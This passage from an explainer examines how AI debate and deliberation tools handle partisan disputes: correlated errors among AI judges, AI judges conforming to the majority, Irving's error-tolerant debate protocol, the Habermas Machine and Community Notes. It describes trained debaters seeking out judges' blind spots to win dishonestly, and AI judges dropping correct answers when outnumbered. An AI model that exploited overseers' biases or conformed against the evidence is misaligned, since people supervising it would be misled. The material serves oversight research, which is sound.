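Loyalties make judges err on the same questions. Suppose residents who oppose the charge are right 90% of the time when the truth favors their side and 30% of the time when it doesn't. If the two kinds of question are equally common, each of these residents is right 60% of the time overall, but the theorem's 71% no longer applies.

| Who decides | Truth suits the opponents | Truth doesn't suit them | Overall |
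|---|---|---|---|
| One opponent of the charge | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Seven opponents | 99.7% | 13% | 56% |
| Seven residents drawn by lot, if 80% of the city opposes the charge | 95% | 33% | 64% |
| Seven residents drawn by lot, if the city is evenly split | 71% | 71% | 71% |

The table assumes that supporters are equally biased in the other direction. Seven opponents do worse than one, because voting makes them almost certain to be right in cases where they were already reliable and even more likely to be wrong in cases where they weren't. In an evenly split city, drawing judges by lot restores Condorcet's result without making anyone less partisan. But if more than two thirds of residents are on one side, adding judges makes the panel less accurate whenever that side dislikes the truth.

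### How often AI judges make the same mistakes

AI judges may also share mistakes, because they have learned from similar data. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much their mistakes overlap. Nine models from seven developers read pairs of sentences and said whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had said.

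The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. By a standard formula, *k* judges with an average correlation *r* are equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes, which is about 2.2 for these nine. Adding more equally correlated judges could never raise this number above 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. If the models had made their errors independently, the panel would have scored about 94%. Some questions were harder for every model, but that explained less than a tenth of the gap between 72% and 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. A council that saw them agree about the congestion charge could easily mistake the verdict for a near certainty.

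Using models from different companies hardly helped. Models from the same developer had only slightly more correlated errors than models from different ones, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46. Kohli estimates that ten people would provide the equivalent of four to six independent votes on these tasks. That estimate is rough because it samples from everyone's pooled answers, which hides any tendency of like-minded people to err together. The sentences used in these tasks also gave nobody a side to defend.

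Asking one model several times is worse still. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among repeated votes from Qwen3 models, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Choosing judges carefully may not help much either. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of smaller models, the best of ten three-judge juries beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points. Picking models that make different mistakes might work better, but without an answer key, developers don't know which questions each model gets wrong.

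### Groups of people after a debate

Carro and colleagues tested panels in their experiments on obscure science and technology by grouping verdicts that people had given individually, rather than by running a separate experiment on voting. They weighted the verdicts either equally or in proportion to each person's stated confidence.

| Verdict | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
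| Individuals, on average | about 47% | about 61% |
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both kinds of vote improved significantly (p = .028), and weighted voting had the highest final accuracy of any method tested with people. But the improvement came mostly from the debate. Before the debate, individuals were right less than half the time, so voting lowered accuracy, as Condorcet's theorem predicts. Afterwards they were right more than half the time, and voting raised accuracy slightly. The gain from debate therefore looks bigger under voting partly because voting starts from a lower accuracy. The percentages are consistent with 72 groups, which would give a margin of about 11 points either side of the final 65.3%, so weighted voting may be no better than an average individual.

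Weighting by confidence can also favour partisan judges, as noted earlier. In its research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests instead giving less weight to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Researchers could measure how well confidence tracks accuracy on questions with known answers. This weighting would reduce the influence of a campaigner who is always certain, but only if she is as overconfident on the test questions as she is about the charge.

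Some participants discussed the debate in groups of two to four before giving a final answer. The discussions lasted 3 to 10 minutes, and a neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. These participants' accuracy was 52.0% before the debate, 63.0% after it, and 62.2% after the discussion. The increase after the debate was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Other participants discussed the question with two AI models, each assigned to argue for one of the answers. Their accuracy was 54.3% after the debate and 57.1% after the discussion, a difference that could easily be chance.

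### Groups of AI judges, and the pull of the majority

For the AI panels, Carro and colleagues gave each judge a true or false belief about the topic. The majority always had one more member than the minority and held the true belief in half of the panels, so accuracy would be close to 50% if every judge kept its belief. Some panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The "diverse" panels drew their judges from five models, and each judge had its own demographic profile.

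| Panel | Accuracy after the debate | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude, required to agree | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven copies of Claude, free to disagree | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven diverse judges, free to disagree | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Accuracy fell significantly under forced consensus (p = .022) and rose significantly among the seven diverse judges (p = .006). The small decline among seven copies of Claude could be chance. Diverse panels of three improved less, and their gain was not statistically significant. Copies of Claude that voted without discussion did better than those forced to agree, at 53.8% for three judges and 55.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Using seven judges instead of three did not reliably change final accuracy under any method.

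Forced consensus lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 81.9% in panels that started with a correct majority. The overall figures imply that it barely helped panels that started with a mistaken majority, whose accuracy rose from roughly 5% to 6%.

In the study's panels of three copies of Claude that were free to disagree, 25% of judges in the minority switched answers during the discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. Whether judges switched apparently depended more on being outnumbered than on being wrong. In the panels that were free to disagree, minority judges with the true belief gave up the right answer 26% of the time, while those with the false belief adopted it 18% of the time. The judges with the true belief had even been slightly more confident than those with the false belief.

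Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern. In panels of seven, minority judges with the false belief corrected themselves 28% of the time, and those with the true belief gave in only 11% of the time. These results don't establish that different backgrounds make judges weigh reasons instead of following the majority. The diverse panels varied both the model and the demographic profile, so the experiment can't show which helped. The panels also included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had corrected more of their assigned false beliefs than Claude when judging alone, so their members may just have been easier to correct.

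A rule requiring agreement encourages judges to change sides just because two others disagree, and a judge who does so looks as cooperative as one who has heard good reasons. If judges are inclined to conform, a council would do better to collect their votes before they talk. Comparing these with a second vote after the discussion would at least show how many judges had moved towards the majority.

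### Debaters who search for blind spots

The researchers in these experiments chose the statements that the debaters defended. A debater trained to win would look for the claims on which its judges are easiest to mislead. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, argue that this could let dishonest debaters win whenever judges make systematic mistakes. They suggest that diverse juries may reduce this risk. As Carro and colleagues summarise the argument, a jury whose members share a bias would still make the same mistake if it were larger. A jury also needs to be accurate on the claims a dishonest debater could steer it towards, which is harder than being accurate on average.

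Suppose each of seven jurors would misjudge 10% of the claims a debater could make. If they all misjudge the same claims, the majority will also be wrong on 10%. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong on only 0.27%, or about one claim in 370. That is a great improvement if the claims arrive at random, but a debater that can search through thousands of them would still find one that fools the majority.

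### Letting a debater overrule the judge

Developers could instead change the rules so that a debate reaches the right answer even if the judge is sometimes wrong. Irving (2025) proposes one way to do this in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. Theorists usually treat debate as a shortcut for a very long procedure in which a person answers many small questions. If that person's mistakes are random, asking enough questions averages them out. But if the resident always misjudges claims about low-paid drivers, asking her more of the same questions won't help. The protocol has to reach its answer without relying on her judgments of those claims.

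The proposal works as follows:

1. Developers assume that the judge would answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, without knowing which ones.
2. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false.
3. Bob chooses a rule that marks some of the questions the judge could be asked. It may mark at most a fraction ε of them.
4. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

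If the assumption holds, Bob could overrule exactly the answers that the judge gets wrong. A false statement that wins only because of the judge's mistakes would then lose. But Bob may also overrule correct answers, so Alice must find an argument that survives whichever answers he changes. Irving says that with debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can win if and only if such an argument exists.

Suppose the resident could be asked any of 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may overrule ten answers. Alice claims that the charge will reduce traffic on most of the 25 main streets, and the resident examines the trial data for each street separately. If she finds a reduction on all 25, Bob can overrule ten of those answers, but the other 15 are still a majority, so Alice wins.

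Now suppose traffic really fell on only eight streets, but the resident misread the data for ten others and counted 18. Bob corrects those ten answers and Alice loses, as she should. But Bob can also reverse correct answers. If Alice had correct data showing a reduction on only 15 streets, he could reverse ten of them and leave her with five. To be sure of a majority, she needs correct data showing a reduction on at least 23 of the 25 streets. A loss for Alice therefore doesn't prove that her claim is false, since it may only mean that her evidence would not survive ten mistakes.

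Bob's rule has to cover every question the debate might reach, and in practice there would be far too many to list. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start. Whenever a question comes up, Cliff says whether to overrule the judge, then returns to the saved state so that earlier questions can't influence later answers. Developers can test Cliff on a sample of questions to check that he doesn't overrule the judge too often. However, Cliff must work out a good strategy before the debate begins, which Irving acknowledges could be very hard.

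### Which questions does ε count?

Saying that the resident is wrong about 1% of questions means little unless we know whether these are the questions people normally encounter or the ones trained debaters put to the judge. Irving warns that the two sets may be extremely different, because debaters might steer towards odd questions that people rarely encounter and often get wrong.

For example, the resident may be wrong about only 1% of ordinary questions about the city, all of them about low-paid drivers. If half of the questions in trained debates concern these drivers, she could be wrong half the time. Whether ε is a fraction of ordinary questions or of debate questions, the debate is then safe but settles very little. In the first case, ε is 1% and Bob can overrule everything she says about the drivers. This keeps her mistakes from helping Alice, but it also prevents Alice from winning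 with any true claim that depends on those answers. In the second case, ε would have to be 50%, and Bob could overrule half of the resident's answers.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI safety, asked how anyone could choose ε by experiment when many of the questions have no answer key. Irving suggested that developers could sometimes get better answers by paying teams of experts to take more time, and then measure how often ordinary judges disagree with those answers. Or they could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that the second method "isn't amazing", since it bases ε on how much caution still allows progress, not on how often people are wrong. The first method is more promising for traffic forecasts than for ethics, where experts with more time might still disagree.

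Dai also objected that the few answers relevant to a particular dispute might all fit within ε. Dai's example was an oracle that can tell whether any given computer program will eventually stop. If the debate concerns one program and ε is a fraction of all possible programs, Bob can overrule every answer relevant to that program. Alice then wins only if she can prove her case without the oracle.

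The objection is especially serious for value-laden questions. Alice can support a traffic forecast with data from many streets, but her case for the charge may depend on a single judgement about how much a low-paid driver's minute should count, and Bob needs to overrule only that one answer. Perhaps the system should then report that the question is unsettled, which would often be correct. But Bob could also overrule a moral judgement that nearly everyone shares, such as that the council shouldn't ignore the drivers' losses altogether.

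In a related exchange, Dai worried that debaters might present judges with kinds of questions the judges had never considered. People handle such questions through philosophical reasoning, which is slow, and they may accept a bad argument early on and then be hard to talk out of it. Irving replied that physicists knew the range of speeds and distances over which they had tested Newton's theory even before they had a better one. Similarly, a debater could argue that a question lies beyond the range where people's existing ideas are reliable, and the system could decline to answer it. Dai doubted that anyone can specify that range for philosophical ideas. Moral questions have no obvious scale, comparable to speed or distance in physics, for measuring how far a new question goes beyond familiar ones.

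### Does partisan error fit the assumption?

The protocol requires the judge's mistakes to be rare. In the COVID-19 experiment described earlier, judges still got about 30% of claims wrong after a debate. If ε were 30% in the street example, Bob could overrule 300 of the 1,000 answers, more than enough to reverse the findings on all 25 streets. However, the judges in the experiment assessed whole claims, and people may make fewer mistakes on the smaller questions that a good debate ends with.

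Partisan mistakes also tend to concern the same subjects and favour the same side, so a debater can find them easily, but developers can often find them too. Irving intends ε to cover mistakes in unknown places and hopes other methods can deal with those in known places. For example, if opponents of the charge tend to misjudge claims about low-paid drivers, the council could send those questions to a panel drawn equally from both sides. It could then reserve Bob's allowance for mistakes that nobody had predicted.

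Changing the debate rules may not be enough if people's judgements are biased throughout. In a comment on the theory of debate, Irving says that the long procedure that debate shortens must itself be safe, and that training must produce debaters who follow it faithfully. Systematic human bias can make the procedure unsafe even if the training succeeds, although a more robust protocol may compensate for some of the bias. Irving gives a non-political example. Many organisations plan to use these methods to supervise AI systems that do safety research, and people love to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work.

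For a question of value, it may be unclear what counts as a mistake. If the resident gives a low-paid driver's minute double weight, Bob can replace her figure with his own, but nobody can say whether he has used part of ε to correct an error or to impose a different opinion. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list biased judgement and "plural and contested values" as separate bottlenecks in human supervision. A rule that tolerates mistakes could help with bias, but it can't settle a disagreement between people who have made no mistake.

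### Superjudges, and who would choose them

Some people may be much better judges than others. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell propose looking for "superjudges", whom researchers might find, train or assemble into groups. They compare them with the "superforecasters" in Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. The superforecasters stayed accurate for years, seemed less prone to cognitive biases, improved with practice and did even better in teams. Among forecasters in general, a short course in probability still had a measurable benefit one to two years later.

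For this to work, skill at judging debates must carry over from test questions to real ones. Irving and Askell note that expertise in one subject often fails to transfer to others, but hope that skill at evaluating arguments might. Subject experts are not always the best judges, since expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. Tetlock, who studied such forecasters, could wait for events to show who had been right. Researchers can check a traffic forecast the same way, but no later event will show how much a poor worker's time was worth.

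Irving and Askell warn that any method of selecting judges needs careful scrutiny in case it introduces bias. Such bias is hard to avoid on a political question. The council might ask transport economists to judge a few practice debates and then keep the residents who agreed with them. If the economists count everyone's minutes equally, this test would remove residents who give more weight to the poor, even those who understood every argument. Excluding anyone who has campaigned about the charge could also bias the panel, because people who stand to lose their jobs may have had more reason to campaign than passengers who would save four minutes.

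A fairer test would measure only how candidates handle evidence, whichever side they are on. The council could give them factual claims with known answers, half unwelcome to one side and half to the other, and keep those who changed their minds when the evidence was good. It could also show them the same argument with the parties' names swapped. Training could use the same exercises. A judge could still pass if she cared more about drivers than about bus passengers.

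Even this test might exclude more people from one side than the other. If 60% of supporters passed but only 30% of opponents did, the council could accept the imbalance, but opponents would then have reason to call the panel rigged. Or it could choose equal numbers from each side, which would mean rejecting some supporters who did better on the test than the opponents it chose. The council would also have to decide which divisions to balance, since a panel with equal numbers of drivers and bus passengers might still include no one who starts work before the buses run.

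## AI-assisted deliberation on divisive public issues

A council that can't agree on who should judge the congestion-charge debate could do without a judge and use AI to help residents exchange reasons with each other. The aim would be a considered or shared view rather than a verdict. This avoids having to choose judges, but a group can deliberate fairly and politely and still agree on a view that is wrong.

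### Deliberative Polling

The best-known method without AI is Deliberative Polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin began developing in the late 1980s to improve on ordinary opinion polls, according to Colorado Politics (2026). Organisers first survey a random sample of the public. The participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small moderated groups and question experts before answering the original questions again. Fishkin says that people who deliberate acquire information and also "weigh the merits of competing arguments". They therefore hear much of what a debate judge would hear, but nobody is rewarded for persuading them.

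*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, the best-known American example. More than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues, while a control group answered the same questions without taking part. Democrats and Republicans began extremely far apart on 26 of the 49 proposals. By the end, they had moved closer on 22 of those 26, significantly on 19 (Stanford News, 2021). Participants also came to dislike the other party less.

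The control group makes it unlikely that events in the news caused these changes. But two parties can move closer because each has corrected a mistake or because each has compromised out of politeness, so the smaller distance between them doesn't show which happened. PolicyEd (2022) says that participants moderated their attitudes in the short run and later went back to their old views, although they remained more likely to take part in civic life. If the correct answer is what people would believe after long reflection, it is unclear whether their views at the end of the weekend or a year later are closer to it.

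Deliberative Polls are also small. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization* describes a weekend with 175 voters. In *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the lab describes consulting 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado in October 2025 about the proposals in Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about people. Finding a moderator for every small group would be hard when consulting a whole city, and researchers have tried to use AI moderators instead.

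### The Habermas Machine, step by step

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a mediator that they built from language models at Google DeepMind. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas. The participants never talk to each other directly. Each deals privately with the mediator, in groups of about five:

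1. Each person spends five minutes writing an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election to choose which statements to show.
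5. The participants rank those statements themselves, and each writes a criticism of the winner.
6. The system drafts revised statements using the criticisms. The participants rank these too, then choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

How the rankings are combined affects which statements succeed. Suppose five residents rank three statements about the congestion charge: "charge everyone", "charge everyone except low-paid workers" and "charge nobody". Two residents prefer them in that order and two in the reverse order. The fifth likes the exemption best and would rather charge everyone than nobody. Only one resident puts the exemption first, but it beats each of the other statements by three votes to two, so it wins under the Schulze method, one of the voting rules suited to this system. Most people can accept the winning statement, whether or not the exemption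 would work.

Tessler and colleagues tested the system with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare it with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to write group statements. These mediators received training and a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred, but they were amateurs and could not revise their statements after criticism. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected the ratings, but participants still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. People outside the groups rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries and no more likely to include the minority's view.

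The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other. A group of five split three to two scores 20, one split four to one scores 60, and a unanimous one scores 100. The average rose by about eight points after mediation, equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth group. In the first of three sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

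Agreement did not rise in a separate experiment where people only read and rated each other's opinions, so the rise in mediated groups seems to have come from the mediation. It may not matter much whether the mediator is an AI, since in an exploratory analysis views also converged when participants preferred the human mediator's statement.

Participants endorsed the group's statement more often than they reported changing their minds. They reported no change in their view after 60% of discussions, but after two thirds of discussions they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did.

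Tessler and colleagues estimated that the mediator gave minority opinions at least proportional weight, although a mediator that seeks approval might be expected to favour the majority. They compared the text of the statements with the text of the opinions. On average, 29% of a group held the minority view. The first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, and the revised statements gave them 0.36, probably because the minority had more to criticise. Overall, opinion still moved towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

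The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly in 2023, with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. They found some evidence that groups moved in the same direction on five of the nine questions. Support rose from 60% to 75% for trying to reduce the prison population, and from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no significant link between the slant of a group's statements and the direction its members moved, although the test could have missed a small effect. But the assembly left out the stages in which participants usually hear experts and establish facts, so the movement could reflect better reasoning or shared misconceptions.

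### How a group can agree on something false

Suppose five residents all believe that most people drive into the city centre, when in fact most take the bus. They write their opinions, and the drafting model produces a statement that begins, "Since most of us depend on our cars..." The second model predicts that all five will like it, and all five do, so the group fully agrees on a statement that rests on a falsehood. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't check facts and that ill-informed opinions can lead it to produce an ill-informed statement.

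If one resident has read the travel survey, she can mention it in her opinion or her criticism. The next draft may then include the correct figure, but it will win only if enough of the other residents like a statement that contradicts them. A newer language model might add the figure unprompted, but a draft without it would still do better in the simulated election if the residents would dislike the correction.

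Alice would gain by exposing this popular mistake in a debate with a persuadable judge, but the resident who knows better in the mediated group gains only the satisfaction of correcting her neighbours.

### Criticism and later work

Critics have objected more to the aim of the Habermas Machine than to its accuracy. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several of their arguments. Volpe (2025) argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas never said deliberation should be organised to end in consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that designers build in a view of the purpose of deliberation when they choose the target, the training data and the voting rule. In the example of the five residents, the compromise won under the voting rule used. A designer who cared most about the worst-off could have used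 a different rule and obtained a different statement.

*Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM commentary on the experiment, calls the findings statistically sound but recommends that AI support the human relationships in democratic life. The private format leaves little room for such relationships. Participants may feel freer to say what they think when nobody can judge them, but they don't get to know the people who disagree with them.

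Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of the objection to consensus. They said that a group statement need not express a single opinion, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of "settled disagreement". Their follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), defines common ground as whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't believe it deeply. "We agree that buses should run faster, but disagree about who should pay" would qualify. Seeking this kind of agreement is less coercive, but the agreement is weaker evidence of truth because people may endorse a statement without fully believing it.

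*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* also suggests a method for much larger groups. It would divide 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, find common ground at each table, combine the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten results. Residents could read the statements at each level and see where their own view had disappeared. If a model instead summarised all 1,000 opinions at once, people might endorse only short, bland statements, and nobody could easily check whether the model had invented some of the opinions.

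AI-mediated deliberation requires people to read, write and return as the discussion develops, however capable the models are. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this as the main limit on such deliberation and proposes delegating the discussion to AI representatives. That would save time, but a resident who never reads her neighbours' reasons can't reconsider her view because of them. Her representative would also have to predict how she would respond to an argument she has never heard.

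Other projects keep people in the discussion and make it easier to join. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) reports that Behrendt and colleagues (2025) tested AI tools on adhocracy+, an online public participation platform. A tool that recommended comments to read increased participation and improved users' opinion of the discussion, without making them feel less in control. Konya and colleagues (2023) used language models to find points of agreement in large online dialogues and turn them into policy guidelines, which won strong support from both sides. These results are useful to a council that wants residents to take part, but they don't show whether the residents' factual claims were correct.

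### Making the conversation more civil

An AI system can also help people talk to each other without proposing what they should agree on. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,574 people in the United States and paired supporters of stricter gun laws with opponents. In some pairs, one person had help from the language model GPT-3, which suggested three alternatives to certain messages before they were sent. One restated the other person's point to show that the writer had understood it, one acknowledged that the other person could reasonably hold a different view, and one only made the message more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit them or keep the original.

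People accepted about two thirds of the 2,742 suggestions. People whose partners received at least one suggestion rated the quality of the conversation four percentage points higher than people in unassisted conversations did. They also scored 2.5 points higher on "democratic reciprocity", meaning willingness to respect opponents and let them argue their case. The effect on reciprocity grew to about six points in conversations with all four planned rounds of suggestions. The people who received the suggestions didn't find the conversation better, but they too became more willing to respect opponents.

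The assistant had no detectable effect on participants' views about gun laws. Argyle and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to improve conversations without steering opinions. However, it makes the assistant less useful to a council trying to reach the truth. If one resident thinks the charge would harm 2,000 low-paid drivers and another thinks it would harm 500, the assistant can rephrase their messages more politely, but it does nothing to find out who is right.

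Civility could still help indirectly by making people more willing to listen to evidence. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* gives some support for this. Counterarguments that combined a respectful tone, proper reasons and a willingness to compromise made high-quality replies about 1.6 to 2 times as likely and made people more open to other viewpoints, but didn't change their political attitudes. In the gun-law experiment, the benefits had also disappeared when Argyle and colleagues contacted participants nearly three months later.

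### Community Notes and the bridging rule

The social media platform X deals with partisanship differently, through a system called Community Notes that doesn't require people to talk to each other or become more civil. Users write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other users rate the notes. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other tend to find it helpful, an approach designers call bridging. By June 2026, about 1.4 million users had written or rated at least one note, according to an updated version of *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025).

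Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the rule, using the system's original name. A statistical model predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how lenient the user is. *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the positions of the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the model infers from the ratings alone. Their product is positive when the user and note are on the same side. *i*ₙ is the note's appeal after adjusting for viewpoint, and it largely determines whether X displays the note.

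Suppose μ is 0.2, all users are equally lenient, and two camps have positions of +1 and −1. One camp gives a partisan note an average rating of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. The model fits these ratings with *i*ₙ = 0.3 and *f*ₙ = 0.4, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 is 0.9 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 is 0.1. Both camps give a more neutral note 0.7, so its *i*ₙ is 0.5 and its *f*ₙ is zero. If 90 of the partisan note's 100 raters come from the camp that favours it, its plain average is 0.82, higher than the neutral note's 0.7. But Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auditing the Auditors* that the basic rule requires *i*ₙ to be at least 0.4, so only the neutral note appears.

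The notes that appear seem to be useful. Wojcik and colleagues found that the notes improved readers' understanding of the claims in a post. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, found that posts received fewer reposts, likes, replies and views once they had a note. According to *Trust the crowd*, YouTube began testing a similar system in 2024, and in 2025 Meta announced one to replace its expert fact-checkers and TikTok launched its own.

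But most notes never appear. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) analysed the notes that users had written by March 2025. Of those calling a post misleading, X displayed 12%. Raters rejected another 3%, and the remaining 85% never reached a clear result. Around the 2024 US presidential election, X displayed 6.9% of election notes, compared with 14.7% of all notes in the same period. It displayed 39% of notes about scams and impersonation. Few people defend scams for political reasons, so people on both sides can easily agree about them.

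*Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) describes a case with an unusually clear answer. After the June 2026 primary, a rumour spread that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. An automated news feed had updated one group of candidates about a minute before the group that included Pratt, who had received 21,870 votes. County records showed this, and a federal prosecutor in the Trump administration called the rumour false. Users wrote 60 notes on posts repeating the rumour, and 51 of the notes corrected it. None of the 60 appeared, apparently because raters on one side wouldn't approve a correction.

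The rule also withheld eight notes that defended the rumour. It is therefore quite good at keeping one side's falsehoods from being published, but it often publishes nothing. It gives less protection against a falsehood that both sides believe. Wojcik and colleagues warn that large groups may rate a misleading note as helpful because it fits their existing beliefs. If drivers and bus passengers both believed that most people drive into the centre, a note making that claim could easily pass the bridging test.

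The rule can also miss some kinds of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found that a single scale was not enough. They found that raters were divided between left and right, but also on a second scale, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. But a model with one scale can't identify notes that appeal to people who differ in their trust of institutions. A council using this rule would again have to decide which divisions count.

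X also changed raters' incentives in September 2022 by making the right to write notes depend partly on whether a user's past ratings had matched the final outcome. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Users who had experienced the change moved further towards the majority than new users did, which suggests that some were adapting to the rule. The same pressure to conform affected some panels of judges. To reduce this pressure, the researchers propose giving more weight to people whose ratings are predictable once the model has allowed for their viewpoint, even if they often disagree with the majority, although such raters can still be consistently wrong.

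### Who has to cooperate, and who stays away

The four designs ask for different amounts of goodwill, and each can leave a falsehood in place.

| Design | What counts as success | How a falsehood could survive | What participants must be willing to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative Polling | Considered opinions, often with less division | The briefing and the discussion both miss it | Give up a weekend and listen to opponents |
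| Habermas Machine | A statement that the group endorses | Most of the group believes it | Describe their views honestly |
| Rephrasing assistant | People feel understood and respect opponents | They discuss it politely | Talk to an opponent and accept some suggestions |
| Community Notes | Approval from people who usually disagree | Both sides believe it, or one side blocks the correction | Sometimes approve a note that hurts their own side |

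Community Notes needs the least goodwill from any one person, because its model adjusts for partisanship. But it fails if nearly everyone on one side votes by party, as happened with the Los Angeles rumour. Users of the Habermas Machine never meet, so they don't have to be civil to each other, but Tessler and colleagues say they must be prepared to contribute in good faith. A resident could overstate her opinion to pull the statement towards her. Ranking the candidate statements limits how much she gains, because she can't place one higher than first, however strongly she feels about it.

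People who lack goodwill may also choose not to take part. Only 44% of participants in the gun-law experiment were in conversations that reached the planned length. Argyle and colleagues compared assisted and unassisted conversations of equal length, which is fair if the suggestions didn't affect who left. But the six-point effect applies only to people who were willing to keep talking to an opponent. On Community Notes, 1% of the people allowed to write notes had written 31.2% of them, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report. The council could draw residents by lot, but it couldn't make the resident who campaigned against the charge spend a weekend deliberating. If she and others like her refuse, the people who remain may find agreement easier, but the rest of the city may not accept the result.

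AI debate needs fewer people to cooperate than group deliberation does, because the debaters are AI systems and the judge is paid and has to read to the end. But the judge can be as partisan as she likes in her verdict, whereas people who choose to spend a weekend listening to opponents have already shown some willingness to reconsider.

### When the AI contradicts people's beliefs

Participants knew that an algorithm had written the Habermas Machine's statements, and most preferred them anyway. But the system chose statements it predicted the participants would like, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would trust an AI mediator that told them something unwelcome.

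Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, studied that problem in three experiments with 804 people. Participants read about an AI system that had detected a suspicious pattern in someone's decisions. In one story, a loan manager was unusually likely to reject mortgage applications from same-sex couples. In another, a judge ruled unusually often against companies accused of pollution. Participants then said whether they trusted the system, whether it was fair, and whether someone should investigate. The researchers expected liberals to welcome the finding about the loan manager and conservatives to welcome the one about the judge.

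The answers depended partly on participants' general attitudes towards AI, but also on whether the finding suited their politics, even after controlling for those attitudes. Liu and Moore conclude that this makes it harder for AI to mediate moral disputes. However, the stories were hypothetical, and the AI in them only detected statistical patterns. A chatbot that could explain its evidence and answer questions might earn more trust or seem more like an opponent.

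If the effect applies to mediators, an AI mediator that corrects residents' mistakes will probably lose the trust of those it corrects, who most need to believe it. A mediator that avoids unwelcome facts will seem fair to everyone but leave their mistakes uncorrected. Residents might more readily accept a correction after seeing an opponent try and fail to refute it, which is a reason to consider combining deliberation with debate.

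### Debate for the facts and deliberation for the weights

The earlier debate tree separated questions about the congestion charge that evidence could settle from those it couldn't. The council could use a different method for each. Alice and Bob would debate the factual branches, such as how many low-paid workers drive in, before a panel drawn equally from both sides. Residents would then receive the results and deliberate about *w*, the weight a low-paid driver's lost minute should have relative to a bus passenger's saved minute.

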